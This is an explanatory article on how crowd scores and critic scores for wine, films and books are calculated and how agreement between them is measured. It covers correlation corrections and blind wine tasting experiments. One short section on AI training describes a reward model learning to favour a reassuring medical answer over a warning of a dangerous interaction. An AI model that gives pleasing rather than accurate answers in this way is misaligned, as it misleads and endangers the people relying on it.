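# Agreement between crowd scores and expert critics in wine, film and books

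## What crowd scores and critic scores record

Wines, films and books receive two kinds of rating. A crowd score summarizes how ordinary users of a platform such as Vivino, IMDb or Goodreads rated an item, usually as an average or as the share of them who rated it positively. A critic score comes from professional reviewers and is either one reviewer's number or a summary of many. The two scores are often close. ScreenCrush compared them for the biggest films of 2025 and found that they were extremely similar for many of the films. When the scores differ widely, people tend to argue about whether the crowd or the critics were wrong.

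*Five Nights at Freddy's 2*, a 2025 horror sequel, scored 16% with critics and 85% with audiences on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The critics' figure is the share of favourable reviews, not an average mark. About one review in six was favourable, and the other five may have been savage or merely lukewarm. The 85% comes from people who chose to see a sequel and then rated it, so it doesn't show that the wider public loved the film. Looper's *2025 Movies That Critics Were Totally Wrong About* includes the film and explains that such adaptations cater to diehard fans, but the two scores don't show that anyone misjudged it. The 69-point gap between them is a difference in level. It doesn't measure what researchers call agreement, which is whether critics and audiences would put a list of horror films in the same order, and is usually expressed as a correlation.

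### How the film scores work

The Tomatometer, the critic score on Rotten Tomatoes, is the percentage of approved critics' reviews that are positive. Rotten Tomatoes labels a film "fresh" at 60% or more and "rotten" below that. Its "Certified Fresh" badge requires a score of at least 75% and, for a film in wide release, at least 80 reviews.

Each review therefore enters the score as a yes or a no. According to Rotten Tomatoes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, some critics submit their own reviews and classify them themselves. A member of staff classifies the rest, consulting colleagues about difficult cases and asking the critic if they still cannot decide. One 2.5-star review can therefore count as a yes and another as a no. The site also converts critics' stars or letter grades to numbers from 1 to 10 and calculates an average rating, but visitors have to click on the score to see it. The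 number of reviews behind a percentage also varies considerably. According to Rotten Tomatoes' *Introducing the Verified Hot Audience Badge*, a film with a box office forecast of $120 million or more needs 40 reviews before its Tomatometer appears, while a small film needs ten, and with ten reviews one critic's change of mind moves the score by ten points.

The audience score on the same site, the Popcornmeter, is the percentage of users who gave the film at least 3.5 stars out of five. This is stricter than the rule for critics, whose three-star reviews may count as positive. For films released in US cinemas since May 2019, the site by default shows only "verified" ratings, from people who bought a ticket through Fandango, the ticket seller that owns Rotten Tomatoes. A second score, one click away, includes all users' ratings.

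Verification shows that a rater paid for a ticket, but it doesn't make ticket buyers typical of the public. *Melania*, a documentary about the US first lady, had 7% from 46 critics' reviews and 99% from more than 1,000 verified ratings, the widest gap on record according to Newser's *Melania Documentary Has a Rotten Tomatoes Record* (2026), which relayed a report in Rolling Stone. Rotten Tomatoes denied that bots had inflated the audience score. The score could be this high without fake ratings, because people who pay to see a film about a serving first lady are likely to like her already. CinemaBlend's *Rotten Tomatoes Speaks Out After Claims The Melania Doc's Score Was Rigged* reported that the audience score drops significantly when unverified ratings are included, but some of those raters may never have seen the film, and neither version of the score samples the general public.

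Metacritic, a rival site, publishes the Metascore, which keeps more of what each critic said. Its staff convert every review to a number from 0 to 100, and where the critic gave no score, they assign one based on the general impression of the text. They then take a weighted average, giving more weight to critics and publications that Metacritic rates higher for quality or standing. Metacritic does not disclose the weights (*Can you tell me how each of the different critics are weighted*, 2023). It explains that it also curves film scores, which generally raises high scores and lowers low ones, so a Metascore of 80 may not mean that the weighted average was 80.

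These choices matter even when both scores come from critics. In an older study of 2,000 high-grossing films, the film data researcher Stephen Follows found nearly equal averages, 53 for the Metascore and 51 for the Tomatometer. For films without an age rating, however, the averages were 59 and 35. Follows concluded that each system is valid but that people should not compare one with another.

IMDb, the largest film database, asks its users to rate films from 1 to 10 and publishes a single score to one decimal place, which is not the plain average of the votes. In *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, Follows examined more than 85 million votes on 73,000 films and found that the official rating was lower than the plain average for almost four films in five. Occasionally it is much higher. *The Goat Life*, for example, has an official rating of 7.1 but an average vote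 of 5.7. IMDb keeps the formula secret because it is meant to blunt mass-voting campaigns, which are common. Follows found that more than 10% of films had an unusually large share of ones, tens or both, compared with films from the same country with similar averages. Men cast 81.7% of the votes in the last demographic data Follows could analyse, which stop at the end of 2015.

### How the wine and book scores work

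Vivino, a wine app, lets its users rate a wine from 1 to 5 and averages the results. Most of the scale goes unused. According to company figures reported by The Wine Daily, the average rating is 3.6, a wine rated 4.0 scores higher than 85% of the wines on the app, and a wine rated 4.5 scores higher than 99%. Half a star can separate a good supermarket wine from a great, rare one. Vivino also equates its 4.0 with 90 points from a critic, a comparison it has an obvious interest in making.

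Robert Parker introduced the critics' 100-point scale in his newsletter, The Wine Advocate, where scores run from 50 to 100. In The Wine Advocate's *TWA Rating System*, 70 to 79 means an average wine, 80 to 89 ranges from "barely above average" to very good, and 90 to 95 is outstanding. Other publications describe the same scores differently. A 78-point wine is average on Parker's scale but "mediocre" on Wine Spectator's. The Wine Advocate's reviewers also score each wine against others of its style, region or grape, so a Beaujolais and a Bordeaux with equal points are not necessarily equally good. The lowest scores may not be published. The critic who writes Northwest Wine Report said that wines he rated below 80 for the magazine Wine Enthusiast went unpublished.

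Goodreads, a site where readers log and rate books, publishes the plain average of its users' star ratings, according to Metrics Toolkit's *Goodreads*. The wording of its labels sets the scale apart. School Library Journal's *To Star Or Not To Star* (2012) listed them as one star for "didn't like it", two for "it was OK", three for "liked it", four for "really liked it" and five for "it was amazing". Only the one-star label expresses dislike, and Upstart Crow Literary's *Goodreads Ratings and How to Read Them* points out that even one star doesn't mean the reader thought the book was bad. Goodreads' *Rating and Review Guidelines* call for a "personal assessment" from somebody who has read the book or tried to. Heino (2025), in *Improving Ratings and Reviews on Goodreads*, announced changes under which people who rate a book before publication must confirm that they have read it.

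A lukewarm verdict fares quite differently from one system to the next:

| Score | Who rates | How the ratings combine | What happens to a lukewarm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatometer | Approved critics | Share of positive reviews | The critic or a staff member calls it fresh or rotten |
| Metascore | Selected critics | Weighted average, then a curve | Enters as a middling number |
| Popcornmeter | Users, by default verified ticket buyers where possible | Share at 3.5 stars or more | Three stars count as not positive |
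| IMDb | Users | Secret formula | Enters with an unknown weight |
| Vivino | App users | Average | Three stars fall well below the app's average |
| The Wine Advocate | Staff reviewers | Reviewer's score, averaged if the wine was tasted repeatedly | An "average" wine gets 70 to 79 |
| Goodreads | Users | Average | Three stars mean "liked it" |

### Enjoyment, excellence and popularity

We can know how a score is calculated without knowing what the raters had in mind. Enjoyment is the pleasure a person got from the wine, film or book. Excellence is a judgment that the item is well made or does superbly what it is meant to do, and a person can judge a book excellent without enjoying it. Popularity is the number of people who bought or rated the item. People commonly treat all three as approval, but an item can have one without the others.

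The critic at Northwest Wine Report tries to keep his judgment of a wine's quality separate from his own taste. He says he would give a high score to a well-executed ripe Chardonnay fermented entirely in new oak, whether or not he would want to drink it at home. A consumer who dislikes oak, he says, would pass on the wine and not think highly of it. On this account, the critic and the consumer could taste the same things and still give different scores.

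Some critics' scores at least partly record enjoyment. Wine Gourd (2018) quotes the editor of Wine Spectator, who told a reader in 1994 that after looking for attributes and flaws "we assign a score based on how much we like the wine overall". Crowd scores can also record admiration. *Schindler's List* is the sixth-highest-rated film on IMDb, but Follows observes that few people would pick it to pass the time, so many of those votes must express admiration. The Wine Society's *What do the star ratings mean?* defines five stars as great pleasure, money well spent and a wine to recommend to others. Both crowd and critic scores therefore mix enjoyment with judgements of excellence, probably in different proportions.

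Scores can also reflect when a wine was tasted. In *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*, Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024) compared Vivino ratings of red Bordeaux with critics' scores from tastings held when the wine was six to eight months old and still in the barrel. They attribute part of the difference to amateurs rating the immediate pleasure of drinking a wine, while professionals try to judge how it will develop. A tannic young wine could deserve a low score for immediate pleasure and a high one for its potential.

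Popularity is easier to separate from the score because sites usually print the number of ratings beside it, but people still confuse the two. The Netflix series *Queen Cleopatra* has 1.2 out of 10 on IMDb, where 93.7% of its 88,000 votes are one-star votes. Critics gave it a middling 45 out of 100 on Metacritic. Its director, Tina Gharavi, told Follows that it reached number four on Netflix worldwide, and that the votes came from a coordinated campaign against the depiction of a Black Cleopatra. If she is right, the 1.2 measures opposition to the series being made rather than enjoyment or excellence, since many of the voters had not watched it.

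### Why no instrument settles the dispute

Crowd scores and critic scores both exist because buyers learn the quality of a wine, film or book only by consuming it. Economists call such products experience goods, a term that goes back to work by Phillip Nelson in 1970. Someone choosing a novel, for example, has to rely on the cover, the price, the author's name or other people's opinions. Dubois explains in *Navigating Quality Signals in the Wine Market* that the problem is worse in wine, because producers know more than buyers do and the range of styles and bottles overwhelms even experienced shoppers.

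For some experience goods, a later test can show who was right. A patient cannot judge a surgeon beforehand, but survival rates can later provide evidence of the surgeon's skill. A laboratory can measure a wine's alcohol, sugar and acidity and detect faults such as cork taint, but it cannot measure how good the wine is, because one drinker may find the acidity fresh and another may find it sour. Film and literature have no comparable laboratory measurements. Follows says there is no objective measure of a film's quality to compare with the opinions of critics or audiences, and that box office takings also reflect marketing and star power.

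Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most common is consensus, which treats a judge as good if other judges agree with him. Kopsacheilis and colleagues use it, but they warn that majorities are sometimes systematically wrong and that a dissenting judge may be adding information the others lack. They also check ratings against the weather. Warm growing seasons and dry Augusts have generally been good for Bordeaux grapes, so sound ratings should be higher for vintages from such years. This is about as close to an outside standard as wine gets, but it cannot settle a dispute between a crowd and a critic over a particular bottle independently of human opinion. The best-known model of this kind, by the economist Orley Ashenfelter, links weather to auction prices, which reflect what people think a wine is worth.

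### Human approval in the training of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also collect approval and use it to shape how the assistant behaves. In the standard method, raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer raters will choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The assistant then produces new answers that the raters never see. The reward model scores these in the raters' place, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

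The assistant learns to supply whatever those raters valued, but a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the rater found the winner pleasant to read or judged it correct. Suppose that one answer to a question about a medicine is short and reassuring, while the other is longer and warns of a dangerous interaction, and that raters without medical training pick the reassuring answer seven times in ten, while doctors pick the warning nine times in ten. The medical facts are the same whoever rates the answers, but the overall winner depends on the mix of raters the developer hired. If lay raters supply more than two thirds of the comparisons, the reassuring answer wins and the reward model will tend to score it higher. If they supply less than two thirds, the warning wins.

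## How to measure agreement between two groups of raters

The mix of raters matters only if the groups value different things, and comparing two published scores cannot show whether they do. That requires the individual ratings behind the scores, for a list of items that both groups rated. The analyst matches the items, puts the raters on a common scale and notes the score gap. The analyst then calculates how well the members of each group agree with one another, and then how well the groups agree. People often skip the within-group step, but without it a low correlation between critics and audiences is hard to interpret, because it could mean that their tastes differ or just that audience members differ widely among themselves.

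### Matching items and scales

For wine, a match means the same producer, label and vintage. Kopsacheilis and colleagues treat each vintage of a château as a separate wine. This makes sense because both Vivino users and the Bordeaux critic Jeff Leve rated the 2005 vintage far above the 2013.

Different raters' scales are hard to match. Cardebat and Paroissien (2015), in *Standardizing Expert Wine Scores*, examined 15 critics of young Bordeaux. Jancis Robinson marks out of 20 but in practice uses only 12 to 20, while Robert Parker's scores run from about 70 to 100. Multiplying Robinson's marks by five ignores this difference in range. Stretching her 12 to 20 onto his 70 to 100 is better, but then only 8% of her scores come out above 90, against more than half of his. Cardebat and Paroissien therefore match scores by percentile, so that a mark higher than 60% of Robinson's becomes the score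 higher than 60% of Parker's. They use only the 1,833 wines that both critics had scored, because otherwise a critic who happened to taste worse wines would look stricter.

A simpler method is the z-score, which is the rating minus that rater's average, divided by that rater's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). A z-score of 1 means the rating is one standard deviation above that person's average. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, used z-scores to compare Vivino users with Bordeaux critics. Converting to z-scores doesn't change the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two raters who scored the same wines, because that correlation already ignores level and spread. The conversion matters when an analyst averages several raters, because a harsh rater would otherwise lower the averages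 of the wines he rated. Z-scores don't correct for differences in what people drank, because a zero means an average wine for that person, whether they usually drink supermarket Merlot or first growths.

### The score gap and agreement

Converting to z-scores erases the score gap, so the gap has to come from the original scores. Here are five imaginary films, marked out of 100 by an audience and two critics:

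| Film | Audience | Critic X | Critic Y | Audience z | X's z | Y's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 75 | 55 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 80 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 60 | 40 | 90 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Critic X scores every film 20 points lower than the audience does, but their z-scores are identical. The correlation is the average product of the paired z-scores, here (2.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 5 = 1, which is perfect agreement. Critic Y has the same average as the audience, 75, but Y's correlation with the audience is −1. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that Y agrees with the audience more than X does.

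Which measure to use depends on the decision. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that raters only need to order items consistently to pick out the highest and lowest, but a fixed cut-off requires them to agree on the level too. A viewer choosing one film from the five could use the audience's scores or Critic X's equally well. A viewer who skips everything below 60 would skip three films using X's scores and none using the audience's.

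### Why averages agree more than individuals do

Each rating combines the group consensus with the rater's own deviation, which might come from a bad mood, a careless tap on the screen or a lifelong dislike of oaky wine. When many people rate the same item, their deviations largely cancel and the average moves towards the consensus. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* gives an example from ratings of how beautiful images were. One participant's ratings correlated with another's at about 0.40, but when the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves and averaged each half's ratings, the two averages correlated at 0.976.

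The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this effect. If r is the average correlation between two raters from a group, the reliability of the average of n ratings is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Analytis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 between amateurs and 0.60 between critics. The formula then gives:

| Ratings averaged (n) | Reliability when r = 0.27 (amateurs) | Reliability when r = 0.60 (critics) |
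|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

On these figures, it takes about four amateurs to match the reliability of one critic, and twenty to match five critics. A crowd score built on a hundred ratings is very reliable even though any two of the raters agree only weakly. Two such scores can correlate at 0.97 even when individual raters correlate at only 0.27, so a correlation between averages is not comparable with one between individuals.

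The formula assumes that the extra raters are the same kind as the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents judging their own child. A researcher can train a third student to rate the child's aggressiveness but cannot find a third parent, so calculating the reliability of ten parents is pointless. Adding raters makes sense for both Vivino users and critics, although more critics with Jancis Robinson's experience are a bit harder to imagine than more Vivino users.

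High reliability doesn't mean that people share a taste. Kramer and colleagues cite work on facial attractiveness in which Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for the reliability of an average, was 0.95 even though private taste counted for as much as shared taste. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners rated the same recordings twice, which made it possible to separate lasting preferences from passing noise. Private taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation, depending on the style of voice. Much of what averaging removes is therefore real preference. Adding another thousand ratings to a wine score may measure the consensus more precisely, but it does little to help a drinker with unusual tastes.

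### The corrected correlation

Noise also weakens the correlation between groups. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show that if the errors in two measurements are independent, the correlation always comes out too low. In one of their simulations the true correlation was 0.8 and the error variance was three quarters of the real variance. By their formula the expected correlation is then only 0.46. Adding more wines to the comparison doesn't help, since each new wine brings its own noise. More raters per wine would help, and so does a correction that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

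corrected correlation = cross-group r / √(within-group r of A × within-group r of B)

The cross-group r is the average correlation between one member of group A and one member of group B. For the Bordeaux ratings it was 0.36, so the corrected correlation is 0.36 / √(0.27 × 0.60) ≈ 0.89.

One amateur's ratings should correlate with the amateur consensus at about √0.27, or 0.52, and one critic's with the critics' consensus at about √0.60, or 0.77. Even if the two consensuses were identical, an amateur and a critic would correlate at only 0.52 × 0.77 = 0.40. The observed correlation of 0.36 is 89% of that ceiling. Amateurs agree better with critics (0.36) than with one another (0.27) because a critic's rating contains less noise.

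The 0.89 is a new calculation from three averages that Analytis and colleagues published, not a finding of theirs, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Raters deviate from their group's consensus independently of one another, both within and across the groups.
- The three averages describe the same wines. This is only roughly true, because each pair of raters had its own set of wines in common, sometimes as few as six.
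- The 120 amateurs and 14 critics or publications in the data represent their groups. The amateurs had each rated more than 50 of the Bordeaux wines on the list, which makes them enthusiasts.
- Both groups rated the same thing, although the critics tasted from the barrel and the amateurs from the bottle.

*Inflation in epidemiology*, a critique of the same correction in medical research, warns that such assumptions may often fail and that the corrected figures can then be spurious. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting a result above 1 as 1.0 and repeats a warning that corrected and uncorrected correlations are not directly comparable. A result such as 1.2 may also mean that one of the three inputs is wrong.

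In another set of Bordeaux ratings, Kopsacheilis and colleagues found a much lower mean correlation, 0.40, between wines' average Vivino ratings and individual critics' scores. The typical average rested on 73 ratings. If the correlations were 0.27 between two amateurs and 0.36 between an amateur and a critic, as in the earlier data, the correlation should have been about 0.68. For averages, the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The reliability here is 0.96 for 73 amateurs and 0.57 for a single critic, which is the mean correlation among the critics in these data. The corrected correlation is about 0.54.

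The gap between 0.54 and 0.89 may reflect differences in who rated the wines and how the ratings were averaged. The Vivino averages include everyone who rated a wine, not just enthusiasts, who may well have learned critics' standards from reading them, so the 0.89 is probably too high for ordinary Vivino users. The averages also use raw ratings, so a wine that attracted generous raters scores higher, and the 0.54 may therefore be too low for any fixed group of users.

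### What distorts the figure

Raters who have read each other's scores break the assumption of independence. The effect depends on who influenced whom, as these variations on the Bordeaux calculation show. The independent values are invented, and each row changes only one input.

| Influence | Observed r | Supposed independent r | Corrected correlation becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.89 |
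| Critics follow other critics | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Amateurs follow other amateurs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Amateurs follow critics | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Copying within a group therefore makes the groups look further apart than they are, and copying across groups makes them look closer. In practice both happen at once, since amateurs who all read the same critic will agree more with one another as well as with that critic. Critics at barrel tastings and Vivino users also know whose wine they are drinking, so a château's reputation can raise all three correlations and push the corrected figure towards 1. Analytis and colleagues note that earlier studies of experts tasting blind found average correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5. They suggest that the 0.60 may reflect greater expertise or shared standards as well as the visible labels.

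Samples that contain only good items usually lower the measured agreement, an effect statisticians call range restriction. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, calculates that a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group would have a reliability of 0.87 in a group with twice the spread, because the errors stay the same size while the real differences between people grow. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the candidates who got in. The Bordeaux list has the same problem, since it consists of Grands Crus and some châteaux's second wines and leaves out cheap Bordeaux.

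Dividing by the within-group correlations only partly solves this. Suppose that across all wines, shared views of quality account for 90% of the variance in each group's consensus, and the group's own taste accounts for the other 10%. The corrected correlation is then 0.90. If we keep only the better wines and the spread in shared quality halves, its variance falls to a quarter, while the variance from taste stays the same. Although no one's opinion of any wine has changed, the corrected correlation drops to 0.225 / 0.325, or 0.69.

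How the good items were selected also matters. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes selection on the measure itself (direct) from selection on something related to it (indirect). Including only wines with 90 points from a critic is direct restriction, while including only expensive wines is indirect, and the two need different corrections. A list of films that either critics or audiences loved is a worse problem, because it leaves out the films that both disliked. The correlation can then turn negative even if the two groups broadly agree about films in general.

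Letting raters choose what to rate can raise or lower the measured agreement. People who buy only wines they expect to enjoy give few low ratings, which narrows the range and tends to lower the correlations. Analytis and colleagues could use only pairs of raters with more than five wines in common, and amateurs who buy the same bottles may also have similar tastes. That would raise the 0.27 and so lower the corrected correlation. The problem is hardest to handle when the audience changes from item to item. Ticket buyers for *Melania* gave it 99%, and a fresh sample of ticket buyers would probably have given it a similar score, so the score may be reliable. But a different crowd rates the next documentary, so correlating the two films' audience scores with critics' scores treats two audiences as one. This usually makes critics and audiences seem to agree less than they do. More ratings from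 the same sort of ticket buyer won't fix this, but comparing the films using people who have seen both will.

Different rating dates mostly lower the correlation between amateurs and critics. The typical Vivino review in Kopsacheilis and colleagues' data came seven years after the harvest, long after the critics' barrel tastings. If one amateur opens a bottle after four years and another after twelve, the difference in timing acts much like noise. The correction allows for this noise because it also lowers the amateurs' agreement with one another. But the correction cannot allow for the difference between barrel and bottle, which separates all the amateurs from all the critics. That difference lowers the correlation of 0.36 between the two groups without changing the critics' agreement of 0.60 with one another, so the corrected correlation is too low as a measure of how far the groups' tastes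 agree. A fairer test would compare scores from critics who retasted the wines in bottle with Vivino ratings from the same year.

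## Blind wine tastings: price, training and enjoyment

Critics who retasted Bordeaux in bottle would still see the label, as Vivino users do, and most people in both groups would have some idea of the price. People tend to like a wine more when they think it is expensive. A blind tasting removes this influence by hiding the wine's name, price and reputation. In these tastings, untrained drinkers generally don't prefer expensive wines, but tasters with some training may slightly prefer them.

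### How a price changes the taste

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Hilke Plassmann, Antonio Rangel and two colleagues published in 2008. They gave 20 volunteers sips of Cabernet Sauvignon in a brain scanner and told them the bottles cost $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90. Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* explains that there were only three wines, though the volunteers believed there were five. According to NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, one wine appeared at both $5 and $45, another at both $10 and $90, and the third only at $35. The volunteers liked the second wine much more at $90, its real price, than at $10. Since the wine was the same, the difference must have come from the price they were told.

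The scanner also recorded more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that researchers associate with pleasure, when the stated price was higher. Rangel told Caltech that this activity was, strictly speaking, "the only hard finding of the paper". He found it hard to believe that the drinkers' experience had not changed, but he had no firm proof that it had. When the volunteers later tasted the wines again without prices, the $90 wine lost its advantage. Caltech reports that they liked the cheapest wine best, whereas *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as no association between price and pleasantness.

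Later experiments have found similar effects, but their results differ on whether a high price raises a wine's rating more than a low price lowers it. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the scanner experiment with 30 people and prices from €3 to €18. The same people also rated the wines blind a week later, which gave a baseline of 5.03. The average rating was 5.21 at €18, hardly above the baseline, and 4.19 at €3, so nearly all of the effect came from the low price. Making people pay for the wine did not change the effect.

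Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, found much the same without giving anyone a false price. He gave each of 53 people at Berkeley, mostly economics graduate students and professors, two glasses of the same wine. One was poured from a bottle with its label and price tag showing, and the other from a bottle in a paper bag. Only 26% of those who saw a $5 bottle preferred its wine to the bagged one, while 59% of those who saw a $50 bottle did. Just 18 people were in the $50 group, so the 59% could easily be chance. Participants could not answer that the two wines tasted the same, which would have been correct. They also saw the label as well as the price, so an expensive-looking design may have influenced their preferences.

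Werner and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 140 visitors to a public event at the University of Basel. A red wine that cost 10 Swiss francs scored 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 6 at its true price, and 3.04 when the researchers said it cost 40 francs. When they said a 65-franc wine cost 16 francs, its score fell only from 2.60 to 2.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Almenberg and Dreber (2011) also found that a high price raised ratings and a low price did not lower them, but the increase occurred only among women.

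Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what counted as expensive. The top price in Schmidt's experiment was only €18, while the Basel visitors believed that a cheap wine cost four times its real price. The experiments are also too small to measure either effect precisely. For comparing crowds with critics, the direction of the effect matters less than the possibility that any rating given with the price in view, including many on Vivino, may partly reflect the price.

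### How to run a blind tasting

In a double-blind tasting, neither the taster nor the server knows which wine is in which glass. A server who knew might pour the champagne differently and give it away. Someone else covers and numbers the bottles beforehand and keeps the list of which wine has which number. Each taster writes down a score before anyone discusses the wine and cannot change it afterwards. Otherwise one confident taster could sway the whole table, and the scores would no longer be independent.

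A triangle test measures only whether people can tell two wines apart. The organiser fills three glasses, two with one wine and one with the other, and asks the taster to find the odd one. The position of the odd glass should vary at random, so that a habit of choosing the middle glass doesn't help. Someone who tastes no difference has one chance in three of being right, so the organiser compares the share of correct answers with 33%.

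The same share of correct answers is stronger evidence when there are more tasters. If 100 people all guess, 33 will be right on average, but at least 41 will be right in about one test out of fifteen, so a score of 41 out of 100 is fairly weak evidence that anyone noticed a difference. A score of 410 out of 1,000 would be very strong evidence that some people did, even though most still could not find the odd glass.

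The organiser can then ask which of the two wines the taster preferred. The organiser counts only the answers of people who identified the odd glass, since the others have not shown they could tell the wines apart.

### Price and ratings in 17 blind tastings

Robin Goldstein, the food and wine critic who later ran the Berkeley experiment, organised 17 double-blind tastings in the United States between April 2007 and February 2008. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) reports the results. The tastings produced 6,175 ratings from 506 volunteers. Each volunteer tasted about 12 of the 523 wines, which cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. For each wine, they answered the question "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded as 1 to 4. About 60 of the volunteers (12%) had wine training, such as a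 sommelier course.

The researchers then fitted a line relating the rating to the natural logarithm of the price. With a logarithm, going from $5 to $10 counts as much as going from $50 to $100, which is closer to how people think about prices than counting each dollar equally. They allowed trained tasters to have a different starting point (lower by 0.448) and a different slope (higher by 0.138). This gives two lines:

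untrained rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

trained rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

A tenfold increase in price adds 2.303 to its natural logarithm. The predicted rating therefore changes by −0.048 × 2.303, or −0.11, for an untrained taster and by 0.090 × 2.303, or +0.21, for a trained one. The rating scale runs from 1 to 4, a range of three units, so these changes equal a drop of about 4 points and a rise of about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Critics' 100-point scales often start at 50, as The Wine Advocate's does, and on such a scale the changes would be half as large.

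The two lines cross where the higher slope exactly makes up for the lower starting point, which happens when 0.138 × ln(price) = 0.448. The logarithm of the price is then about 3.25 and the price is $25.70. Below that, the lines give lower ratings for trained tasters than for untrained ones, and above it they give higher ratings:

| Price | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
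| $15 | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| $25.70 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $50 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| $150 | 2.10 | 2.34 |

Every rating in the table is a little better than "okay". A $150 bottle costs thirty times as much as a $5 bottle, but untrained tasters rate it only 0.16 lower and trained tasters only 0.31 higher. Training seems to reverse the relationship between price and rating, but price makes little difference to either group.

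### How far to trust the result

Price and training together explain only 0.5% of the variation in the ratings (an R² of 0.005). A low figure is normal for individual ratings, which reflect a lot of personal taste and noise. But when Goldstein and colleagues gave each taster a separate baseline, the model explained 18% of the variation. A taster's generosity therefore matters far more than the wine's price. The price slopes barely changed, to −0.064 for untrained tasters and +0.087 for trained ones, so the finding is not just a result of generous people having tasted the cheaper wines.

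The evidence is also stronger for untrained tasters than for trained ones. If price made no difference to untrained tasters, a slope this far from zero would turn up only about once in 80 such studies. For trained tasters it would turn up nearly once in ten, so the result is significant only at the 10% level. If price affected both groups equally, a difference this large between their slopes would turn up about once in 67 studies. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that trained tasters responded to price differently from untrained ones, but not that they definitely liked expensive wine more. The April 2008 working paper by Goldstein and colleagues reported indications of a "positive" relationship for trained tasters, which the published version more cautiously calls "non-negative".

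Even these odds are probably too favourable, because the calculation appears to treat the ratings as independent, although about 12 people rated each wine. If one $60 bottle happened to be unpleasant, all 12 would mark it down, and the analysis would count their ratings as 12 independent pieces of evidence against expensive wine.

A bigger problem is that few of the wines were expensive. Excluding the cheapest and most expensive tenths, prices ran only from $6 to $15. Only roughly 600 ratings were of wines above $15, and if trained tasters gave 12% of those, they gave about 70. Decanter's *Price more important than taste* reported that the tasters preferred a $9.99 sparkling wine from Washington State to a $150 Dom Pérignon, but that result concerns only one pair of bottles.

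Goldstein and colleagues repeated the analysis on the wines between $6 and $15 and found steeper slopes, −0.182 for untrained tasters and +0.239 for trained ones. They take this as evidence that the result is robust, and it does show that a few extreme bottles were not responsible for it. But the untrained slope is almost four times as steep as before. Either the wines above $15 did better with untrained tasters than this steeper line would suggest, or the wines below $6 did worse. A single straight line therefore doesn't describe the whole range well. In the restricted sample, the training adjustments are −1.044 and +0.421, which moves the price at which the two lines cross from $25.70 to about $12. Neither price is a reliable estimate of where trained tasters start to enjoy wine more than untrained ones.

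Ashton's *Wine as an Experience Good* partly fills the gap by testing red Bordeaux and white Burgundy costing $20 to $119. Members of a wine club rated their enjoyment in four blind tastings. Price and enjoyment were unrelated in three of them, and in the fourth the members enjoyed the more expensive wines less. In Basel, Werner and colleagues also found no significant differences in pleasantness when visitors blind-tasted wines costing 10, 32 and 65 francs. Both studies used only a few wines, so they can't rule out a modest preference for expensive wine in general. But neither found any sign that untrained drinkers start to prefer the more expensive bottle once prices exceed $15.

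The researchers think it quite likely that highly educated people and people who worked in food and wine were over-represented among Goldstein's volunteers. Some of the "untrained" tasters may therefore have known a good deal about wine, which would make the difference between trained tasters and the general public look smaller than it is.

The question on the form was ambiguous as well. "Overall, how do you find the wine?" could mean "Did you enjoy it?" or "Is it any good?" If trained tasters tended to judge quality while everyone else rated their enjoyment, the two slopes could differ even if both groups enjoyed the same wines. Even if trained tasters did enjoy expensive wine more, the data cannot show whether training gave them that taste or people who already had it were more likely to take a course.

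### Whether drinkers can taste the difference

People who don't prefer an expensive wine may be unable to distinguish it from a cheap one, or they may notice the difference and not care for it. Roman Weil, an accounting professor, used triangle tests to separate these two explanations. Most of his tasters were University of Chicago MBA students and alumni, and their companions. In a text quoted by Wright (2013) in *The Reserve*, Weil described them as experienced and enthusiastic wine drinkers but not experts.

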